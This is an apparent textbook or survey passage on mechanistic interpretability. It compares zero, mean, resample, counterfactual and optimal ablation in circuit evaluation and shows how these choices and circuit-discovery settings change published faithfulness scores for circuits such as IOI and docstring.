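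## Experiments comparing zero, mean, resampled and optimised replacement values

Zhang and Nanda varied how they corrupted the prompt. Other researchers have kept the task and the component fixed and changed only the value that replaces the activation. Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson compared six such values in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, which introduced optimal ablation.

### The best constant

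Optimal ablation inserts the constant with the lowest expected loss, which Li and Janson measure against the intact model's output. For a component A and a constant a, let

g(a) = E[ L(output on X with A set to a, normal output on X) ]

where X is a random prompt from the task and L is a loss, here KL divergence. The optimal constant a* is the value of a that makes g(a) smallest.

No formula gives a*, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent, starting from the mean activation. When they ablate single components, they train a separate constant for each token position. For circuits, they use the same constant for a component at all positions. They also restrict each attention head's constant to vectors the head can write to the residual stream.

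The best constant never gives a higher expected loss than a replacement drawn independently of the prompt. Let g(a) be the expected loss when A is always replaced with a. When A is resampled and the draw is a, the expected loss given that draw is also g(a), because the draw is independent of the prompt. The overall expected loss is the average of g(a) over all draws. This average can't be lower than the minimum of g, which is the expected loss with the best constant. Zero and mean ablation are special cases in which every draw is the same.

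The best constant can be far from the mean. In the earlier absolute-value example, the component writes +1 or −1 and its mean is 0. Optimal ablation would replace its output with a constant +1 or a constant −1, and the result would never change.

The proof doesn't cover counterfactual prompts paired with the original, because the replacement then depends on the prompt. Suppose a component writes 5 or 15 depending on the sentence template, plus or minus 1 depending on the name, and the readout copies this number. Its four possible values are 4, 6, 14 and 16. If they are equally common, the best constant replacement is 10, which gives a mean squared error of 26. Patching from a prompt with the same template and the other name changes the readout by 2, which gives a squared error of 4. The counterfactual has a lower loss because it preserves the template information.

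### Single components in IOI

Li and Janson ablated every attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on IOI prompts. They made counterfactual prompts by replacing the names in each sentence with random, distinct ones. The "counterfactual mean" is the average activation over these prompts.

| Replacement value | Average loss (KL divergence) | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of this loss, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
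|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Li and Janson attribute the gap between optimal ablation and the other independent replacements to spoofing, in which the replacement inserts misleading information. A constant removes all the information the component carried about the prompt, so any damage beyond that of optimal ablation must come from what the replacement adds. By this reasoning, for the median component, spoofing accounts for about two-thirds of the measured effect of mean ablation and over four-fifths of the effect of resampling.

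That conclusion depends on defining a component's importance as the smallest loss the model could have without it. Li and Janson concede that there may be no rigorous way to show that any one definition of importance is right. They trained the constants to produce the low loss in the last row, so that result isn't independent evidence for the definition.

The rank correlations are better evidence, because the training did not reward agreement with counterfactual patching. In this trained model, mean and resample ablation match the counterfactual ranking about equally well, although they disagreed in the three-component example. Zero ablation matches it much less closely.

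The two middle columns of the table together imply that some components have large effects under counterfactual patching and much smaller ones under optimal ablation. For the median component, optimal ablation gives 89% of the counterfactual loss, but the average counterfactual loss is more than eight times the average loss under optimal ablation. The components with this large gap probably include ones that a researcher would most want to identify, and the table doesn't show whether counterfactual patching overstates their importance or optimal ablation understates it.

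### Circuits

To compare replacement values on circuits, Li and Janson searched for sets of connections that reproduce the model's output with all the others ablated. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections in their scheme. Their search method assigns each connection a probability of being kept, samples which connections to keep or partly ablate, and uses gradients to adjust the probabilities. For optimal ablation, it trains the replacement constants at the same time.

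For IOI circuits of 1,000 connections, optimal ablation gave a loss 32% lower than counterfactual patching, 62% lower than mean ablation and 88% lower than resampling. A circuit of this size would therefore seem to explain much less of the behaviour to a researcher who resamples than to one who uses optimal constants.

Li and Janson also scored the circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best automatically found circuit of the same size had a loss 29% lower than the manual circuit's on IOI and 42% lower on greater-than. Under the other methods, circuits with fewer connections than the manual ones had losses 84–85% lower on IOI and 70–84% lower on greater-than. Li and Janson argue that the manual circuits probably contain the important components, so a measure that rates them as close to the best possible is more believable. This argument depends on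 the manual circuits containing those components, and the IOI circuit failed the completeness test that Wang and colleagues set for it.

Resampling did badly on IOI partly because the prompts come from several templates, so a resampled activation may come from a name when the current token is a verb. The loss from resampling was relatively low on Greater-than, which has only one template. Counterfactual patching avoids this mismatch by keeping most tokens the same, but that isn't always possible. In Li and Janson's example, adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later token by one position, so patching would put the activation for "a" where the one for "city" should be. Using a single constant for all positions avoids this problem, which Li and Janson see as a major advantage for studying ordinary text.

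### Factual recall

Li and Janson then repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with a trained constant instead of adding Gaussian noise. They trained the constant on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the rest. The average probability of the right answer was 30.6% on the clean prompts, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant.

The experiment measured how much of the lost probability came back when attention layers were restored at the final token. Restoring layers 30–34 together recovered 42.6% with the constant replacement value, whereas the highest recovery for any five-layer window with noise was 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15–23, the average recovery was only 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. With the constant, layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8% alone, which no single layer did in the original experiment.

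The peak is higher partly because Li and Janson trained the constant to make the restored run match the clean run as closely as possible. The same training should also have raised the recovery in layers 15–23, but recovery there stayed near zero. The contrast between layers is therefore more convincing than the height of the peak. These figures concern attention at the final token, so they don't settle whether middle MLP layers recall facts at the last subject token, a claim that the token-swap results had weakened.

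### Can a constant work too well?

Optimal ablation uses gradient descent to find a replacement value that preserves the output, and that value can work by activating another part of the model. *Causal scrubbing* describes a hypothetical model that falls back on module M3 when module M2 outputs zero. Optimal ablation of M2 would tend to find zero, which triggers the fallback, and M2 would look unimportant even though the model normally relies on it.

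Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may activate mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task. They argue that a model is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms for a complex task, because redundancy would waste capacity. This argument is weak for IOI, where the Backup Name Movers are a known case of redundancy.

They have a better answer to a related worry, that training the replacement constant could make the model perform better than it did intact. They score the ablated model by its KL divergence from the intact model's output. The intact model has a divergence of zero from itself, so no ablation can beat it. If they had scored against the correct answers instead, a constant could have lowered the loss by disabling the Negative Name Movers, which reduce the model's preference for the correct name.

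Another objection is that the component may never produce the optimal constant on a real prompt. Li and Janson reply that nearly every intervention has this problem. A neuron's value can usually be predicted closely from the other neurons in its layer, so changing it alone creates a combination the model wouldn't produce, even if the new value is common. In their view, what matters is whether the replacement gives later layers false information about the prompt, and a natural activation from the wrong prompt can do that too. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a particular constant is harmless. A low loss means that the output stayed close to the original, but the model may have computed it in an unusual way.

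Optimal ablation can also overstate the effect of removing a component's information. If the component normally carries exact information about the prompt, there may be no value that later layers process as "unknown". Even the best constant then gives those layers wrong information, which adds to the measured loss.

### Zero against mean ablation

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, compared zero and mean ablation in a transformer with 58 million parameters that edits strings. The model performs six unary operations, such as copying or reversing a string, and four binary operations, such as joining two strings or deleting the first of two. For each operation, the researchers searched for a small set of individual activations that preserves the model's output when everything else is ablated. They ran the search once with zeros and once with each activation's mean over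 prompts for that operation.

The faithfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the divergence between the circuit's output distribution and the full model's. With mean replacement values, the circuits for unary operations scored above 0.94 and those for binary operations scored between 0.90 and 0.99. Replacing with zeros gave similar results for the binary operations but not for the unary ones. The unary circuits were less faithful, and the patterns found with means did not reappear.

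The two replacement values also produced circuits of comparable size but with notably different activations, even when the zero-ablated circuit was highly faithful. Mondorf and colleagues found identical circuits when they repeated the search with different random seeds, so randomness in the search doesn't explain the difference.

The unary circuits were more sensitive, probably because they are generally smaller. A smaller circuit leaves more of the model to ablate, so the output depends more on the replacement values. The model was trained with dropout, which can make a network more tolerant of zeros, but the dropout rate was only 20%, and these experiments removed a much larger share of the activations at once.

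Means also depend on the reference set, which complicates their use. When Mondorf and colleagues merged the circuits for two operations, they had to choose which operation's means would replace the activations outside both circuits, and the merged circuit depends on that choice. Zero ablation requires no such choice, so the order of merging makes no difference. A mean-ablated circuit therefore includes both the activations it keeps and the constants that replace the rest.

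Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, took their means from a much broader set, the model's training data. They trained transformers on Python code with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss when every node outside it (such as a neuron or attention channel) was frozen at its mean. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit they describe for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

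Gao and colleagues' choice of reference set makes the test more demanding. The prompts for the quotation task differ only in the type of the opening mark. If a researcher patched in activations from the paired prompt, the rest of the model would still carry the information that a string is open, and the circuit would only have to supply the type of mark. An average over all kinds of code doesn't contain that information, so the circuit has to supply it as well. They also ran the reverse test, ablating only the circuit, and task performance fell severely.

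### When zeros and means agree

Zero and mean replacement values gave much more similar results in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which covers five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions. For each example, the study selected the top 10% of components by estimated importance, then kept those selected in at least half of the examples. It did the same for individual MLP neurons. The importance estimates came from two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) and RelP (relevance patching).

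The study then ablated each circuit and measured its necessity and specificity gap. Necessity is the drop in accuracy from ablating the circuit minus the drop from ablating the same number of randomly chosen components of the same types, as a fraction of the intact model's accuracy. The specificity gap is how many percentage points further accuracy on a task falls after ablating its own circuit than after ablating another task's circuit.

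| Circuit | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Zero and mean replacement both supported the main conclusion that circuits made of neurons were much more specific to their task than circuits made of whole components, which were barely specific. Accuracy drops under the two values correlated at 0.97 for components, and at 0.86 (EAP-IG) and 0.80 (RelP) for neurons. The choice of value could still change individual results. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the necessity of RelP's neuron circuits fell from 0.49 with zeros to 0.36 with means.

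The replacement value probably mattered less here than in the string-editing model because the two studies were designed differently. Mondorf and colleagues let the replacement value influence which activations entered the circuit, and then ablated everything else. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used the same circuits for both values and ablated only the circuit, which leaves most of the model running normally. It also measured accuracy, which is insensitive to small changes.

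The random control matters more to these results than the choice between zeros and means. Ablating many components damages a model regardless of their function, so a fall in accuracy alone is weak evidence about a circuit. On the Boolean logic task, necessity was low, even though the circuits reused largely the same components across examples. The specificity test adds a second control, which changes the interpretation of the table's first row. Ablating the circuits in that row did far more damage than ablating random components, but ablating another task's circuit did almost as much.

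Random control components can be difficult to match to the circuit in size and type. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition consists of about 24 of the model's 26 MLP layers, which leaves too few for a matched control. The circuit's necessity score may therefore partly reflect a general difference between MLP layers and attention heads.

### Mean against resample ablation

Causal scrubbing helped make resampling a common alternative to the mean. To test a hypothesis about what a model computes, the researcher replaces activations with ones from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, and checks whether the model still performs as well. If performance falls, the hypothesis has left out something that affects performance.

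*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) compares resampling with mean ablation in an image classifier. The classifier's smallest version, MambaVision-T, has six attention blocks, in which every patch of an image attends to the others, and six Mamba blocks, which process the patches in sequence. Kousar and Zia ablated each block in turn on 50,000 images.

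Resampling and mean ablation ranked the 12 blocks almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Although resampling uses real activations, it lowered accuracy significantly more than mean ablation for seven blocks and significantly less for none. The average difference was 0.18 percentage points, which is substantial given that mean ablation of one block lowered accuracy by only 0.34 points on average. Kousar and Zia attribute the difference to the size of the change to the activations, which is typically √2 times as large with resampling, as derived earlier.

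### Comparing an ablation with a shuffled one

If the size of a change can explain the difference between two ablation methods, it might also explain much of the damage from either one. Kousar and Zia tested this for mean ablation. Replacing a block's output x with its mean adds the vector (mean − x) to the residual stream. As a control, they added the same vector at the same place with its channels in a random order, which preserves its length but removes any relation to what the block computed. They averaged the results over ten shuffles.

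In MambaVision-T, the shuffled change lowered accuracy about as much as the real ablation. Mean-ablating the most sensitive block lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, and the shuffled version lowered it by about 1.3. Averaged over all blocks, the difference between the two drops was 0.016 points, with a 90% interval that included zero.

The damage depended heavily on where the change entered the model. Changes of about the same size relative to the residual stream caused a drop of 0.58 points at one attention block and 0.08 points at one Mamba block. A researcher running an ordinary ablation study might conclude that the attention block computes something more important, but the model may just be more fragile at that point. MambaVision always places attention blocks after Mamba blocks within a stage, so the experiment can't separate the effect of block type from the effect of position.

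Kousar and Zia applied the control to two attention-only classifiers, Swin-T and DeiT-Small, to check that it can detect meaningful content. They also calculated a content share, the typical difference between real and shuffled damage divided by the typical real damage. A share of 0 means that shuffling reproduces the damage of every block.

| Model | Average damage per block (points) | Content share |
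|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 0.91 |

The control clearly separates real from shuffled ablations in DeiT-Small, so it is sensitive to content. But a high share doesn't always mean the real ablation was worse. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled change caused a drop of 10.1 points and the real one a drop of only 1.4. Shuffling can move large values into channels whose values are normally small, which may be more disruptive than removing the block's output. Kousar and Zia therefore added a second control for MambaVision that flips the signs of randomly chosen channels and leaves every magnitude in place. This control led to the same conclusion.

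The results still depended on the metric. The real ablation reduced accuracy significantly more than the shuffled one in only one of the 12 blocks in MambaVision-T. The two ablations had different effects on the log probability of the correct class in almost every block, with the real one doing more damage in some blocks and less in others. The rank of the correct class among all 1,000 classes hardly differed, so Kousar and Zia conclude that the blocks mainly changed how confident the model was.

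Content mattered much more when Kousar and Zia ablated whole groups. Removing all six attention blocks lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the individual effects. Shuffled changes to the same six blocks lowered it by 7.8 points, even when they used the same shuffle for every block in a stage so that the changes could still reinforce one another. For the six Mamba blocks, removal lowered accuracy by 3.9 points and shuffled changes lowered it by 1.8. The blocks therefore carry information the model needs, but the model can largely compensate for losing any one of them.

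## Published circuits scored again under other ablation methods

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it, which replaces most of the model's activations at once. The published faithfulness of 87% for the IOI circuit comes from one version of this test. Miller and colleagues tried several other versions, and the same circuit's scores ranged from below 0% to well above 100%.

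### Seven studies and their methods

Each test involves six choices. The table gives the choices that Miller and colleagues found in seven published studies. A node is a whole component, an edge is the connection from one component to another, and a path is a chain of connections. The complement is everything outside the circuit.

| Study | Granularity | Component type | Value | Token positions | Direction | Set |
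|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias (2020) | heads, neurons | node | resample, clean | all | restore | circuit |
| Factual recall (2022) | layers | node | resample, clean | specific | restore | circuit |
| IOI (2022) | heads | node (testing), path (discovery) | mean | specific | ablate | complement |
| ACDC (2023) | heads, MLP layers | edge | resample, corrupted | all | ablate | complement |
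| Docstring (2023) | heads | node | resample, clean | all (testing), specific (discovery) | restore | circuit |
| Greater-than (2023) | heads, MLP layers | path | resample, corrupted | all | ablate | complement |
| Sports players (2023) | heads, MLP layers | path | resample, corrupted | specific | ablate | complement |

Some of the studies came close to using the same method. The greater-than and sports-player studies, for instance, differ only in token positions.

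The result expected of a good circuit depends on the last two columns. On a clean prompt, ablating the circuit should destroy the behaviour, and ablating the complement should preserve it. On a corrupted prompt, restoring the circuit's clean activations should bring the behaviour back, and restoring the complement's should not. Ablating the complement and restoring the circuit both test whether the circuit is sufficient, but they are not equivalent, because restored activations can pass their signal on through connections outside the circuit. Ablating every outside connection prevents this.

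Even establishing which method a study used can be hard. According to the survey, the docstring study restored clean activations to its circuit, but an appendix to the same paper describes the test as ablating the circuit's complement. For the sports-player study, the survey lists resampling as the replacement value, while Miller and colleagues' forum post summarising their results lists mean ablation.

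### Ablating heads or connections

Ablating a head changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating a connection changes what only one of them receives.

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of heads with particular connections between them, but they tested it by ablating heads. This test left every connection between two circuit heads intact, including some that are not part of the circuit, such as the direct connection from the Previous Token Heads to the Name Movers.

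Ablating whole heads instead of individual connections can hide a mistake in a circuit. Suppose that head A sends a signal to head B, which adds 3 to the logit difference. Head A also lowers the logit difference by 1 directly, so the full model's logit difference is 2. A researcher overlooks the direct effect and describes the circuit as A → B → output. Ablating all other heads leaves the direct effect in place, so the circuit still produces 2 and scores 100%. Ablating all other connections removes the direct effect, so the circuit produces 3 and scores 150%, which shows that the description is incomplete.

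### Rescoring the IOI circuit

The score in these experiments is the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers:

recovery = (circuit's logit difference / full model's logit difference) × 100%

A score above 100% means the circuit prefers the correct name more strongly than the full model does, and a negative score means it prefers the wrong name. The ideal is 100%, so 150% is worse than 87%.

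Miller and colleagues compared ablating heads with ablating connections, mean ablation with resampling, and respecting the circuit's token positions with ignoring them. When they ablated connections and respected the token positions, average recovery rose to nearly 150%. This result worried them most because this version of the test comes closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed about the model. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated heads. Ignoring the token positions also consistently lowered the scores.

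Recovery also rose steadily as Miller and colleagues computed the means over more ABC prompts, and about four prompts were enough to reproduce the published 87%. They suspect that code used for the original study split the requested number of prompts between the sentence templates, which left only a few for each mean. They attribute the trend to traces of particular names that remain in a mean over a few prompts and push the model towards particular wrong answers.

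The earlier formulas for a linear readout support this explanation. If a component's contribution has variance σ² and the mean comes from n independently drawn prompts, the mean squared effect of ablating the component is:

σ² (1 + 1/n)

With n = 1 this is 2σ², the same as for resampling, which is mean ablation with a reference set of one prompt. It falls to 1.25σ² with four prompts and 1.01σ² with 100, approaching σ², the value for ideal mean ablation. This could explain why resampling and small reference sets both lowered the IOI circuit's score.

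The original prompts also mix two name orders. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is a BABA prompt, where A is the answer (Mary) and B is the repeated name (John). ABBA prompts put the answer first, as in "When Mary and John". The circuit scored consistently higher on BABA prompts, so its overall score depends on the proportion of each.

### How the order of averaging changes the score

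Recovery varied widely between prompts. For the middle half of the prompts, it spanned up to 50 percentage points, and on a few prompts it exceeded 10,000%. The circuit matched the model reasonably well on average, but it did so on few individual prompts.

The most extreme scores probably say little about the circuit. They arise when the full model barely prefers one name, so that the formula divides by a number close to zero. Such prompts also make the overall score depend on the order of averaging. For example:

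| | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3.2 | 80% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 500% |
| Average | 2.05 | 1.85 | |

Dividing the average logit differences gives 1.85 / 2.05 = 90%. Averaging the two recovery scores gives (80% + 500%) / 2 = 290%.

Wang and colleagues scored the IOI circuit by averaging first and then taking the ratio. When a reviewer questioned this, they replied that the order made no difference because averaging is linear. Miller and colleagues point out that the order does matter for ratios, though not for differences. They consider it more natural to take the ratios first and then average them, which gave the circuit a substantially higher score.

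The ratio of averages is a weighted average of the individual scores, with each prompt weighted by the full model's logit difference. In the example, prompt 1 counts 40 times as much as prompt 2. This makes sense if the aim is to explain the model's preference, since the model hardly shows one on prompt 2. But both methods can hide failures. If the full model's logit difference is 4 on each of two prompts and the circuit's is 0 on one and 8 on the other, both methods give 100%, although the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt.

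Dividing by small numbers explains only part of the variation between prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used KL divergence, which involves no such division, to search for the prompts on which a circuit differed most from the full model. Under resample ablation, the IOI and docstring circuits both failed to match the full model's behavior on some ordinary prompts.

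### The docstring and sports-player circuits

Heimersheim and Janiak found the circuit for the docstring task in 2023. They reported that the circuit predicted the right argument on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model, when they resampled heads and ignored token positions.

When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the circuit did much worse under resampling than under mean ablation. Limiting the circuit to its specified token positions also reduced its score sharply, which suggests that its heads matter at positions the circuit leaves out. But the same restriction had raised the score in IOI.

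The original comparison was also weak because two systems can have similar accuracy without getting the same prompts right. With accuracies of 56% and 58%, the model and the circuit could both be right on as few as 14% of prompts.

Changing the replacement value had the largest effect on the sports-player circuit. The prompt for Pythia-2.8B is a sentence such as "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by the same sentence about Phil Simms with the sport missing. Accuracy is how often the correct sport, out of football, basketball and baseball, scores higher than the other two. The circuit did well under mean ablation, but its accuracy fell to zero under resampling.

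When Miller and colleagues ablated the whole model, accuracy was about 33% under mean ablation, which is chance level for three sports, and 0% under resampling. Each corrupted prompt named an athlete from a different sport, such as Babe Ruth, so resampling steered the model towards a specific wrong answer. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* calls this effect spoofing.

Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the low score does not refute the original study, which aimed to find where the model recalls an athlete's sport, not every part of the model that the task needs. When they ablated the circuit itself, performance collapsed under both mean ablation and resampling, which suggests that the study did find where the recall happens.

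### A test on programs with known circuits

In a trained model, a low score could result from a flaw in either the circuit or the test. Miller and colleagues therefore also used two transformers compiled with Tracr.

One of them, X-Proportion, computes at each position the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. Given y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. The model has two layers with one attention head each, but the program doesn't use the first head or the second MLP layer. That leaves the input, the first MLP layer, the second head and the output.

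The disputed connection runs from the input directly to the head, which uses it only for each token's position. This information is the same on every prompt, so resampling replaces it with an identical copy. The model still works, and the connection appears unnecessary. Zero ablation deletes the information and the model fails, which makes the connection appear essential.

The 2023 paper that introduced ACDC counted this connection as part of the true circuit, in line with zero ablation. But the three discovery algorithms it tested all used resampling or an estimate of it. Two of them, Subnetwork Probing and Head Importance Scoring, also ranked components rather than connections. The paper converted their results by including every connection between two important components, even if the connection did nothing. None of the algorithms fully recovered the listed circuits.

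Miller and colleagues redefined the true connections as those the model needs under resampling, and adapted the two component-based algorithms to rank connections. All three algorithms then perfectly recovered the circuits for X-Proportion and for a second program that reverses a sequence. ACDC already worked with connections, so the new list alone could account for its improvement. For the other two, both the list and the algorithm changed, so their results don't show how much each change contributed.

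### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit depends on the ablation as well as the prompts, because "the ablation partly determines the task". Whether X-Proportion's circuit includes the input connection depends on whether working out token positions counts as part of the task. For IOI, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation to explain how the model predicts that a name should come next, and mean ablation to explain only how it chooses between the two names.

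A commenter on Miller and colleagues' forum post made the best argument against this conclusion. The commenter argued that if a researcher states the question clearly enough, there is one correct ablation, and that there seems to be a choice only because the question is vague. Miller and colleagues agreed, and replied that this was what they had meant.

A disagreement remains, because the commenter also argued that mean ablation and resampling approximate the same quantity. Let f(x, y) be the output when the circuit processes prompt x and the rest of the model holds the activations from prompt y. The quantity is the average of f(x, y) over typical prompts y. Mean ablation averages the activations first and runs the model once, while resampling runs it with the activations from a single y. On this view, the two methods differ in how well they estimate that average.

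The sports-player result is consistent with the commenter's view. Resampling gave the fully ablated model 0% accuracy because every corrupted prompt featured an athlete from a different sport than the original prompt. If the corrupted athletes had come at random from three equally common sports, about a third would have played the correct sport, and accuracy should have been about 33%, as with mean ablation. The choice of a different sport for each pair therefore affected accuracy more than resampling itself did.

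Several of the IOI differences don't look like differences in the task either. Nobody intends to study a task defined by four reference prompts, so a small reference set just gives a poor estimate of the mean. If the hypothesis is about connections, testing heads tests the wrong hypothesis, and Miller and colleagues agree that the test should match the circuit in this respect. The order of averaging only affects how a researcher summarises the results.

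The conclusion is best supported for the information that the ablation leaves in place. Even for that information, the type of ablation matters less than the reference set. Another comment pointed out that averaging over ordinary web text would remove the cue that a name comes next, just as zero ablation does, and Miller and colleagues accepted the correction.

Some ablations may also be bad tests whatever the task. A commenter on the forum post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns that a search which zero- or mean-ablates many parts of a large network can produce almost any result. The search can ablate important parts whose effects happen to cancel, so that the few remaining parts appear to explain the behaviour. The commenter reports seeing similar effects in related work, but only suspects that they occur in other published circuits.

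Newer models also show this sensitivity. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), circuits for the docstring task found by resampling from corrupted prompts scored 0.00 under mean ablation in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but one in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. Circuits that passed under other ablations generally kept most of the model's connections, which suggests the replacement value matters more as researchers ablate more of the model.

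### How much discovered circuits vary

The results so far come from testing the same circuit in different ways, but repeating the search with slightly different prompts or settings can also produce a different circuit.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate the importance of every connection. They resampled the original prompts with replacement to make 100 new datasets and ran EAP-IG on each. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. They also measured each circuit's error, the share of prompts on which its answer differed from the full model's. The table gives the average Jaccard index, with the average error in brackets.

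| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.67 (11%) | 0.39 (66%) | 0.34 (69%) |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 (8%) | 0.66 (80%) | 0.69 (75%) |
| Greater-than | – | 0.42 (21%) | 0.33 (21%) |

Across all models and tasks, the average overlap was 0.56. It was higher, at about 0.80, when they paraphrased the prompts.

Many of the Llama circuits hardly worked. On IOI they failed to match the full model on about two-thirds of prompts, so it is not very surprising that they also differed from each other. The greater-than circuits are better evidence of instability, because they matched the model on about 80% of prompts but still shared well under half of their connections.

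Changing the search settings could leave the circuits with even less in common. For greater-than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues changed both the replacement value and the way of combining scores across prompts, and the overlap fell to 0.086. This is partly because the circuits differed in size. One had 28 connections and the other 10, so the overlap could not have exceeded 0.36, and they shared three connections. For IOI, two variants of the method produced circuits of six and nine connections that shared only one, an overlap of 0.071. Both circuits were wrong on 69% of prompts.

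Méloux and colleagues generated 330 greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small by varying the data and several settings together. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections ever appeared in a circuit, and seven appeared in more than 80% of them. The circuits therefore all came from the same small part of the model, but they mostly differed in which of its connections they included.

Gradient estimates add noise, but exact measurements also vary. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was often about half its mean. Méloux and colleagues leave open the possibility that a unique circuit exists, because more data or better estimates could reduce some of the instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) supports this caution. Circuits from CEAP, another gradient method, were about as faithful as EAP-IG's and overlapped with each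 other at least as much when the prompts changed.

Variation between prompts can also be informative, because a model may solve different prompts in different ways. The same study found that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, so it searched each template separately. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) warns that averaging importance scores over all prompts can merge several mechanisms into one circuit, and groups the prompts before searching. In one example from Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for three-operand problems also handled two-operand problems, but the circuit for two-operand problems did not handle three-operand ones.

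The choice of search method can change a circuit more than the choice of task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The results also depend on how finely the method divides the model. A task's circuit covered 89% of the typical EAP-IG circuit for a single prompt when the units were whole components, but only 4% when they were individual neurons.

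### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Two circuits can share few connections and still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task. The prompt contains five random words, a target word and ten distractors, followed by the first five words again, and the model has to repeat the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

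The low overlap in connections between circuits for different frequency bands was weak evidence that the circuits were specialised. In the largest model, that overlap averaged 0.37, and circuits from repeated searches within one band overlapped only slightly more, at 0.39.

To test whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared in all five bands and added those that appeared in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the band the added connections came from and by 0.733 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the original band. They also swapped internal activations between bands, and in all but the smallest model the output followed the swapped-in activation at least 94% of the time. Whole circuits were less interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for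 rarer words reached 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits for common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. The team attributes this to the rare-word circuits being larger.

They also trained small transformers to use two different mechanisms, because a method that always reported a shared mechanism would have given the same result. The models learned to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The test can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least in small models trained to have them.

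Bayat Makou and colleagues also compared keeping individual connections with keeping whole components. When they kept only the connections shared by all conditions, accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across models. When they kept every outgoing connection of the components involved, it ranged from 0.51 to 0.99. In the largest model, accuracy was 0.85 higher under this more lenient test. Testing connections, the stricter test, lowered accuracy here but had pushed the IOI score above 100%, so it can change a score in either direction.

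Their comparison of replacement values is less convincing. Under resampling, the added connections helped their own band slightly more than the others, by 0.016–0.029. This advantage vanished under zero ablation and was not statistically significant under mean ablation, so the team attributes it to resampling. But under zero ablation, the three largest models had almost no accuracy left to compare. Under mean ablation, the estimated advantage in those models was larger than under resampling (0.068 compared with 0.016 in Pythia-410M, for example), though too uncertain to be significant. For a second task, subject–verb agreement, the team itself warns that significance under one ablation but not another doesn't show that the two disagree.

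In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that no circuit is the definitive explanation of a behaviour. They searched GPT-2 for one IOI circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. With every other connection set to zero, each circuit still ranked the correct name above the wrong one on 100% of prompts. They take this as evidence that the model normally contains several independent mechanisms for the task.

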